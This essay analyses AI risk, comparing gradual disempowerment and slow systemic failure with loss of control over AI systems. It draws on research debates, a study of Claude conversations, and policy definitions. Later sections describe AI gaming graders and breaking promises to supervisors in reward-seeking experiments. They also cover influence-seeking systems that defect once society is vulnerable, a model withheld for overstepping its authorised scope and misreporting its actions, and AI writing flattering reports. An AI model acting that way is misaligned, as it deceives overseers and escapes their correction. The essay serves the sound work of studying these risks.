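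Resistance can also fail. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" (AI companies, their suppliers and their employees) with the money and political power to defend the technology. A government that crushes an uprising may emerge stronger, and the failed revolt could delay change for decades.

The biggest problem for Jedlička's critique is that resistance could itself trigger a collapse. Suppose protesters force a city's supermarkets to switch off their AI purchasing tools overnight. The human buyers left years ago, so nobody orders the food. A social singularity is by definition a sudden shock, and a society that has lost its fallbacks would struggle to survive one. Jedlička's argument is therefore better evidence against a smooth decline than against a collapse.

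His point about differences between countries is harder to answer, because a permanent collapse would have to happen everywhere. If AI spreads unevenly, some countries will still have buyers, caseworkers and engineers who can work without it, and they could help the others rebuild. A defender would have to show that those countries rely on the same models and data centres as everyone else, or that the wars would reach them too.

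## Whether people could lose influence without any collapse

People could also lose their influence over the world while its systems keep working. Suppose a benefits office decides every claim quickly and correctly, without outages, but under rules that voters, ministers and courts can no longer change. Human influence over that office would be close to 0 on the scale that Sienicki and Sienicki propose, which runs from 0 to 1 and rates people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

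Jan Kulveit and five colleagues give the fullest argument that this could happen, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They make six claims.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function.
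3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse. For example, a rich company can lobby for rules that make it richer.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to stay alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

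Much of the argument depends on the second claim. A government that needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people underrate this protection because they have never lived without it. The third claim is easier to doubt, because pensioners do little paid work and politicians in many democracies still court them for their votes. But most other adults in those democracies do work, so we can't tell from this example how governments would behave if nobody's work mattered.

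### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live well, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their needs or protect themselves.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer than before, but their spending is a small part of the total | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and food |
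| State | Public services are good, but officials have little reason to listen to citizens | The state treats citizens as a cost or a security risk, and they can't resist it |
| Culture | AI makes most of what people read and watch, and they enjoy it | Ideas that harm people spread freely |

Invented figures can show how the first might turn into the second. Suppose people do all the spending in an economy of £100 billion. Thirty years later the economy has grown to £1,000 billion. People spend £200 billion of that, and AI-run firms spend the rest on one another's products. People are twice as rich, but they now do a fifth of the spending. Suppose the firms also start buying land. A family that used to spend a tenth of its income on land will have to pay half of its doubled income for the same land if the price rises tenfold, and all of it if the price rises twentyfold.

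One online commenter wanted more concrete scenarios from *Gradual Disempowerment*. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had written one four years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Automated companies make deals faster, so the others have to automate too. The automated companies in materials, construction, power and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

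People benefit for years. By the time they agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep producing and eventually use up or ruin things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch attributes the disaster to a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that continues no matter who fills each role in it, rather than to any single person or AI system. Here the process is competition. If one manager refuses to automate, a rival takes her customers.

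But a firm could be just as automated and efficient and still serve its shareholders, who presumably want to survive. Competition explains why firms automate, but not why the owners of the most successful firms would stop getting what they want. The ending also goes beyond gradual disempowerment to loss of control, because people try to stop the companies and fail.

### Who would own the wealth

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, challenges the whole economic argument by pointing to ownership. Even if nobody earns wages, he argues, people will own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can run more copies of them, and competition among the copies could push wages down to the cost of the computers, leaving the AI nothing to save. If wages stay higher than that, governments can tax them at more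 than 50 per cent and hand out the money. People would not need to be good investors, since AI could invest for them.

Davidson therefore expects wealth to become highly concentrated but to stay in human hands. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households already own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that owning shares protects people less than it seems, because it is hard to own a slice of everything while new kinds of company are transforming the economy. (Another participant added that most Americans could not legally buy shares in the leading AI companies, though Anthropic has since gone public, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026.) Property and tax payments also depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson answered that they already do. But a pensioner who loses her pension may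 starve, because she can't fall back on earning a living as a worker who loses her savings can.

Alaska is a mild example. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend because of a budget shortfall, and the state's highest court upheld the veto. Alaskans could at least fall back on their wages and vote against the governor.

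Kulveit also distinguishes money that officials collect in someone's name from money that the person controls. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends it.

Davidson's argument is a good answer to the simple economic claim that people would lose influence because they lose their wages. It does not refute a harder version, in which people who live on dividends or benefits rely on a state that no longer needs them.

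### States that don't need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues discuss how states rely on citizens for tax revenue, security forces and the legal system. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to educate its people. Automated police and weapons would remove a restraint on governments, because soldiers can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to understand or contest them without help from AI.

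The comparison for tax revenue is with *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from a natural resource, usually oil. They have less need to bargain with their people because they depend less on taxing them. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, concluded from data on 113 countries that oil does make governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect.

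*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI, also compares income from AI to income from natural resources such as oil, using Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo as examples. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for anyone to conclude that good institutions saved Norway. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, as the United States would be when the money from AI arrived. But the comparison may be too reassuring, because oil states still need people as soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could do those jobs.

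Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers work on a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Suppliers measure this use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. They want governments to pass such a tax before losing the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that lived on the revenue could end up much like an oil state. The proposal might reduce that risk by taxing AI services sold to final consumers and exempting those sold to other businesses, so that the government would collect more when ordinary people had money to spend.

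Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and asks why they would let competition or cultural change push them out of power if they had AI that told them the truth.

Kulveit replies that leaders have less control than this assumes. A president or chief executive largely serves the organisation in return for money and status. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance.

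Davidson answers that leaders would see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is probably that institutions already often depart from their official aims, as Australia's welfare agency did when it used Robodebt to pursue welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe.

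Kulveit gives the British monarch as an example of formal power without real power. But as another commenter pointed out, English kings were forced to give up power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew they could be removed too. This looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment, and the power went to other people.

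If power ended up with a few people, everyone else might be as powerless as if AI held it. They might have a better chance of regaining influence, though, because rulers quarrel and die, and their successors sometimes share power again. Automated security forces would make such sharing less likely, because a ruler would need the support of fewer people.

### Who decides what people want

Ideas have always needed living people to spread them. A religion that forbade growing food would soon die out because its followers would starve. Once AI can do the work and write the books, ideas that are bad for people could survive much longer. Davidson thinks this is one of the best points in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

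He doubts that it leads to disempowerment, because people would still be the ones paying for culture. Some would fall for manipulative material, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. Kulveit objects that this argument treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Kulveit also argues that influence doesn't require wealth, since people in India and Pakistan who earn very little run anonymous accounts that affect political debate in America.

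*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as proof that algorithms can radicalise politics and shift elections, which overstates the evidence. Experiments on feed ranking found small political effects or none, but they could not measure effects on a whole society, so whether algorithms have such effects across a society remains open.

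AI could also help people resist losing influence. One commenter suggested that the French court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because no writer on its side was as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 per cent of AI-written material, that 1 per cent might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose to read it.

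### Whether honest advice would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the problem would mostly disappear if developers could build AI that reliably did what one particular person wanted. People would ask it where a proposed way of running a company or ministry would lead, and choose another if it predicted that they would lose control. Shareholders, directors and ministers all want to keep their power, so they would do this even if they weren't generous or cooperative. If people lost control of some organisations anyway, other organisations could take those ones to court.

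Greenblatt worries that some people would use AI to seize power from others, which he thinks could be very unpleasant for many. But he doubts that all of humanity would lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Kulveit asks who would seek this advice and what they could do with it. An honest assistant might tell a citizen that only drastic reform of the government would help, then refuse to assist with anything that looked like destabilising the state. Political leaders can already get good advice, but they often appoint bad advisers. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that even fully aligned personal AI might not solve collective action problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by going ahead. On climate change, for example, governments have done too little despite decades of clear warnings from scientists.

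A defender of the paper illustrated the argument with a contest between two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same, but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender expects A to win. Greenblatt replied that B's AI could seek power in the same way, as long as it kept B's people alive and let them eventually decide how to use the gains. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since one estimate in the discussion puts the cost of feeding everyone on earth at only about 1 per cent of world output. Giving them today's standard of living would cost far more, at least until the economy had grown a great deal.

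The disagreement depends largely on whether staying in charge reduces a group's wealth once or slows its growth every year. Suppose A and B start with equal wealth and A's grows by 10 per cent a year. If B pays a tenth of its wealth once and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47 per cent of the total. If staying in charge slows B's growth to 8 per cent a year, its share falls to 29 per cent after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100.

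Greenblatt leans towards the view that making AI trustworthy would take extra effort only once, because trustworthy AI could help make its successors trustworthy. His critics expect every new system to take extra effort, because careful checks take time and a rival can skip them. Nobody has measured how much extra effort is needed for AI that can run whole organisations.

Davidson tried to construct the best case that everyone could be disempowered, though he considers this much less likely than a seizure of power by AI or by a few people. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Eventually even the companies' executives have no honest adviser. He was not fully persuaded, but he found the case "more convincing than I expected".

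### What people let an AI assistant decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the preference for flattery. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count unless she needs it to understand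 the world or act on her values.

Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, they looked for users who asked the assistant to settle moral questions for them, and for replies that confirmed a user's delusions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

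Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

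The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the assistant.

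Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase, but a change in who sends feedback might. As Claude improved, for example, fewer people may have bothered to report ordinary mistakes, so troubled conversations would make up a larger share of those with feedback.

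Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. This fits Davidson's worry about flattery, although users who regretted an action gave lower ratings than average. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Picking the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often Claude gave disempowering ones.

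The rates come from single conversations with one company's assistant, so the researchers couldn't see what users did afterwards. The ratings are also uncertain. More than 95 per cent were within one step of a human's rating, but on a four-step scale that is a loose test for something so rare. If the model wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

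The study doesn't measure anyone's influence over an economy or a state. Someone could have accurate beliefs and excellent AI advice without any political power, or let AI write their love letters and still help vote out a government. Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could connect how individuals use AI to what happens in society. Before AI replaces people outright, people who work with AI will probably outcompete those who work without it. If their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy and culture could start to drift while people still hold the jobs. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

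Whether individual distortions add up also depends on their direction. Suppose AI leads 100,000 voters to switch between two parties. The margin between the parties will typically change by about 600 votes if each voter is equally likely to switch either way, but by 200,000 if the same model pushes them all the same way. Sharma and colleagues measured how often AI might distort people's judgement, but not whether it pushes them in the same direction. Better evidence about societies would come from public records, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often elected officials try to overrule an AI system and succeed.

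## What loss of control means and where the two risks meet

If voters, ministers and courts can no longer change how a benefits office works, many people would say they have lost control of it. Official documents mostly define loss of control more narrowly, in terms of AI systems that nobody can direct or stop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at enormous sacrifice, if at all. In a footnote, the report limits its discussion to *active* loss of control and excludes *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

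The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Confusingly, the code calls all four "systemic risks". In EU law, the term means a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most capable models. A welfare department could cause a slow systemic failure with an old, unremarkable model, and that failure would not be a systemic risk in this legal sense.

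*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control more widely, to include both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively give it up. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report* because it limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases. If every office that relied too heavily on a chatbot counted as a loss of control, emergency teams would soon start ignoring reports.

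### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this literature never defines control. It focuses on whether people control the AI, but people ultimately care about whether they can get things like food. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must also be something that won't happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. By this definition, a person, a company or all of humanity can have control, and each needs four things to have it.

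1. *Setting and resetting goals.* Someone who can't find a job must be able to try a different kind of work, or decide to retire.
2. *A control loop.* This means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, and then sensing again. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room.
3. *Requisite variety.* This term from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby means having enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to cope with whatever happens. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety. So does a powerful one whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year.
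4. *Aligned parts.* The goals of each part must serve the goals of the whole wherever the two meet. A delivery company doesn't mind if a driver spends his evenings learning the guitar, but it does mind if he practises when he should be delivering parcels.

The city that ran out of food after a flood had the first of these, since it could still decide to feed everyone. But its control loop was broken, because the remaining staff could see the empty shelves but had never placed an order by hand. It also lacked requisite variety, because the smaller farms had closed and the shops held little spare stock. Its purchasing tools selected the cheapest reliable supplier, which served the city's goal only until the port closed.

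Nobody in that city lost control of an AI in the narrow sense, though, because any of the supermarkets could have changed its purchasing tool's instructions or switched it off. Slow systemic failure is therefore a loss of control only in Chin and colleagues' broad sense. Gradual disempowerment can also be a loss of control, and it may remove even the first requirement, as in the benefits office whose rules nobody can change.

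Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For instance, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may become unable to try cases properly, even though no AI is running the courts. Control also depends on who is trying to achieve what. A shepherd controls a flock without directing each sheep, and a government can use AI to strengthen its own control while reducing its citizens' control.

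The broad definition is useful for working out what has gone wrong, because each of the four requirements suggests a different repair. It is less useful as a warning, because it also covers ordinary losses. A farmer whose crop fails in a drought has lost some control in this sense, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this kind have existed for a long time. So "loss of control" on its own is used here only in the narrow sense.

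### Misuse, accident and structure

Another way to sort these dangers is by cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, start with two familiar categories. *Misuse* is the unethical use of AI, such as forging a video. An *accident* is harm from an AI system behaving in an unintended way, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They add a third category, *structure*, where a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings so that harm follows even if everyone means well and every machine works.

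One example is the European railways in 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, countries had to mobilise their armies quickly and all at once, or not at all. Some historians think this helped start and widen the First World War, though others disagree. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended.

A risk is probably structural if the danger would not have been much smaller had a single person or company behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. Slow systemic failure fits this description well. If one supermarket chain in the flooded city had kept its buyers, its own customers would have been better off, but most of the city would still have gone hungry.

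Loss of control usually counts as an accident, because the AI does something its developers did not intend. It can also be misuse, if someone deliberately directs an AI to undermine human control. The accident may also have structural causes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe show with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

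An AI developer that shortens its safety tests to keep up with a rival is under the same sort of pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the categories overlap, so something with a structural cause can also be an accident or misuse.

### The two risks side by side

| | Slow systemic failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Many organisations replace people and programs with AI, each for its own sensible reasons | AI systems act outside human direction, and people can't correct or stop them |
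| Does it need misaligned aims? | No | Usually, though a person could also direct an AI to undermine control |
| Speed | Years of accumulation, then perhaps a collapse within days | Possibly days, possibly years of growing influence first |
| Warning signs | Empty posts, untried fallbacks, shrinking stocks, many firms using one model | Models that exceed their authority in tests or misreport what they did |
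| Who is responsible? | Many adopters, and regulators who could have set rules for all of them | Mainly the developer, and whoever gave the AI its powers |
| What would stop it? | Fallbacks, spare capacity, varied suppliers, rules that bind every competitor | Better training, tests before release, limited permissions, an off switch that works |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that even loss of control will emerge gradually, as models influence more social and economic decisions.

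A more important difference than speed is whether there is a definite event to report. Under the EU code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure normally has two days to tell the authorities. That could work well if an agent brings down a power grid. But the supermarkets lost their buyers and their spare stock gradually over fifteen years, and no single event in that time would have triggered the requirement to report.

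The table's answer on responsibility is open to dispute. In a comment on the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. If others hear the word that way, officials could use it as an excuse. But a regulator that chose not to require every supermarket to keep a fallback bears some of the blame, even though no single supermarket could have prevented the failure.

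### Traders who can stop their own programs

The flash crash of 2010 is a borderline case. It resembled a loss of control in that no person was directing share prices for several minutes. But the trading programs followed their owners' instructions, each firm could stop its own programs, and a five-second pause in trading halted the fall in the E-Mini market. The programs were also far simpler than the general-purpose AI that the *International AI Safety Report* covers.

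So the crash was not a loss of control in the narrow sense, though it would have been if the programs had kept trading after their owners told them to stop. It was a brief loss of control in the broad sense, since people who wanted to sell shares at a reasonable price couldn't. Nobody controlled the market even though the owners controlled every program, which is a typical structural problem.

### A hospital that can't use the off switch

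Suppose a hospital's AI sets drug doses and assigns beds for 600 patients. It follows instructions, and its off switch works. But the hospital has cut its staff over the years, and the remaining staff could safely care for only 400 patients without the AI.

Whether this counts as a loss of control under the EU code depends on what "ability" means. The managers can press the switch, but doing so would put 200 patients in danger. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, it more clearly does not count. Doing without the AI would be extremely harmful, but the AI is still under human control because doctors can correct a dose and engineers can change the program.

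The remedy is a better guide than the wording to which risk this is. The hospital can solve the problem by training more nurses and practising working without the AI, without changing the AI's aims, so this is an early stage of slow systemic failure. If the AI began to override the doctors' corrections, extra nurses would still help, but the hospital would also need a different AI.

Many real cases would be harder to classify, because the hospital might not know why the AI keeps giving a bad dose. The cause could be an ordinary error, or training could have given the AI the wrong aim. The doctors should correct the dose in either case, but only a wrong aim would give them reason to distrust everything else the AI does.

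### Christiano's second scenario

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a catastrophe that belongs in both columns of the table. It starts with training, in which developers in effect try out a huge number of possible systems and keep whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence might score very well, because doing good work is an excellent way to get more responsibility. From outside, it could look the same as a system that simply does good work.

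Organisations then give influence-seeking systems more and more to do. For years the systems behave well because that is how they gain influence. Eventually a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures disrupt others, and people find that they can't keep things running by themselves. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain by taking what they can than by working with failing institutions. Christiano expected an unrecoverable catastrophe to come at a moment like this, when society is already vulnerable.

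The scenario requires both dependence and misaligned aims, so removing either would prevent it. If the systems had no aims of their own, people would still face something like the flood, but nothing would be working against the repairs. If people could still run power stations and food supplies by hand, they could switch the systems off and rebuild.

Christiano's 2019 argument was weakest in its claim that training could produce influence-seeking systems that would be hard to weed out, because he had no experiments showing that this happens.

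### Evidence that models pursue unintended aims

Researchers have since found that training can give AI unintended aims, but they have not found that it produces the patient, influence-seeking systems Christiano described. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

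In one study, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested for a more general problem called *reward-seeking*. During training, an automated grader scores what a model does. A reward-seeking model tailors its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers or users want something else. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model acts identically to one that is trying to do what its developers and users want.

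In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

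The models came from different points in a training run for OpenAI's o3. With an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the other copy 24 per cent. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

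In a separate test, the researchers compared an ordinary model with a copy whose training had rewarded cheating on tests. When the grader's supposed preferences changed, the ordinary model's behaviour shifted by 33 points on average and the copy's by 86.

This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour, because the two copies differ only in what the documents taught them. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI sold to customers would behave. As a side effect, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer in the early version, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

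Reward-seeking is also not the same as power-seeking. Some models might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, while others might pursue it to protect some further aim, such as avoiding changes to themselves. Only the second kind resembles the systems in Christiano's scenario, and Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between the two.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

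The newer model did worse, which is a reason not to assume that alignment improves automatically with each release, though the result doesn't show how often either model overstepped. The episode is also mildly encouraging, because the tests revealed the problem and OpenAI acted on it even though it had a commercial reason to go ahead with the release. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

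The *International AI Safety Report* sets out three conditions for loss of control. The AI must have an unintended aim, it must be capable enough to undermine human control, and people must have put it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the report judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. But it found that the time agents could work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7-fold by December, so the judgement may already be out of date. The Singapore document, published in August, still described the evidence as being about particular capabilities, not a full loss of control.

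### How slow failure makes loss of control more likely

Replacing people with AI helps create the third condition, opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report* divides opportunity into how critical the AI's surroundings are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that drafts orders for a supermarket's buyer needs little access or permission. Once it replaces the buyer, it needs access to suppliers and bank accounts and the authority to sign contracts. The supermarket can't withhold all of that and still have the AI do the buyer's job.

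Replacing reviewers can be just as dangerous. A reward-seeking model may behave well for as long as it expects someone to check its work. Højmark and colleagues warn that when nobody checks, its behaviour is no longer tied to what its developers intended. A benefits office might test such a model under close supervision, find that it does excellent work, and dismiss the reviewers, which would remove the model's reason to do that work well. An aligned model would carry on as before, but the office could not have learned from the test which kind it had.

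Organisations that use the same model are all exposed to any unintended aims it has. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. One flawed training run could put the same fault into hospitals, banks and ministries, although the developer could also repair every copy at once.

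### How misaligned AI makes slow failure more likely

AI systems with unintended aims can also do slow damage without seeking power or taking over anything. Suppose the benefits office has its AI write the weekly report on errors, and training has taught the AI to produce reports that managers like. The reports would look reassuring while the errors piled up. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the office's control loop would have failed at the first stage, sensing.

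Withdrawing a misaligned model can also do harm. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without cutting off any customers because none relied on it yet. If a developer found the same problem in a model that had been running payrolls and hospital wards for five years, withdrawing it would cause a shared-model failure, because thousands of organisations would lose a component on the same day.

A developer could restrict the model instead, but Chin and colleagues note that tighter rules tend to reduce the range of things a system can do. If a supermarket forbids its purchasing AI to sign contracts with new suppliers, a misaligned AI has fewer ways to cause trouble, but an aligned one can't buy flour from a new mill after a flood. Having a person approve each new supplier would solve this, provided that the supermarket still employs someone who can judge suppliers.

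Better alignment would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it could make slow failure more likely, because managers will replace more people with AI that they trust. Alignment could also help prevent slow failure, since an honest AI could warn managers that their stocks are too low or that nobody has practised the fallback.

The two risks do not always make each other worse. A misaligned AI needs electricity, chips and, for now, people to maintain them, so an economic collapse could stop it. A frightening early failure of either kind might also persuade organisations to keep their staff.

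Keeping trained staff helps against both risks, partly because it lets managers act on weaker evidence. Suppose the hospital suspects that its AI is misaligned. Switching it off would lead to 20 deaths, and leaving it on would lead to 50 if the suspicion is right and none if it is wrong. Managers trying to save as many lives as possible should switch it off only if they think the suspicion is more than 40 per cent likely to be right (20 ÷ 50). If trained staff could take over with only one death, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent.

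## How the two risks are weighed against each other

A government or charity dividing its money between slow failure and loss of control has to judge how likely each is, how bad it would be, whether people could undo it, how much warning they would get, and how much good extra effort would do. It has much less evidence for these judgments than hospital managers would have for estimating how many patients would die if they switched off an AI they suspected of misalignment. Neither risk clearly ranks higher on all five questions.

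### What the probability estimates mean

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who puts those alternatives at 20 per cent would therefore put this outcome at 2 per cent, or at 0.1 per cent if they put the alternatives at 1 per cent. If a slow process leaves a few hundred company owners in charge and everyone else powerless, Davidson counts that as concentration of power. The comparison also leaves out a collapse caused by missing fallbacks. Davidson spent a couple of days on the question and calls his notes very rough.

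Duvenaud's figure is much higher. He told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, defining doom as the destruction of "almost everything that I value". Wiblin had asked him to split the figure between acute and gradual disempowerment, but he gave one number for both. He would lower it to 5 or 10 per cent if he thought a future of competing machines was good in itself, because he would then fear only a lasting regime with the wrong values. So two people who agree with all his forecasts could give figures at least 60 points apart because they disagree about whether that future is good.

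The survey that best separates the scenarios is now old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 answered. Respondents estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had happened, assuming that AI had led to an existential catastrophe. The scenario closest to slow damage was the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other scenarios".

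Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70 per cent or more, yet 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also conceded that their definition of an AI catastrophe was unclear, since it could include disasters that people might have prevented by using more AI.

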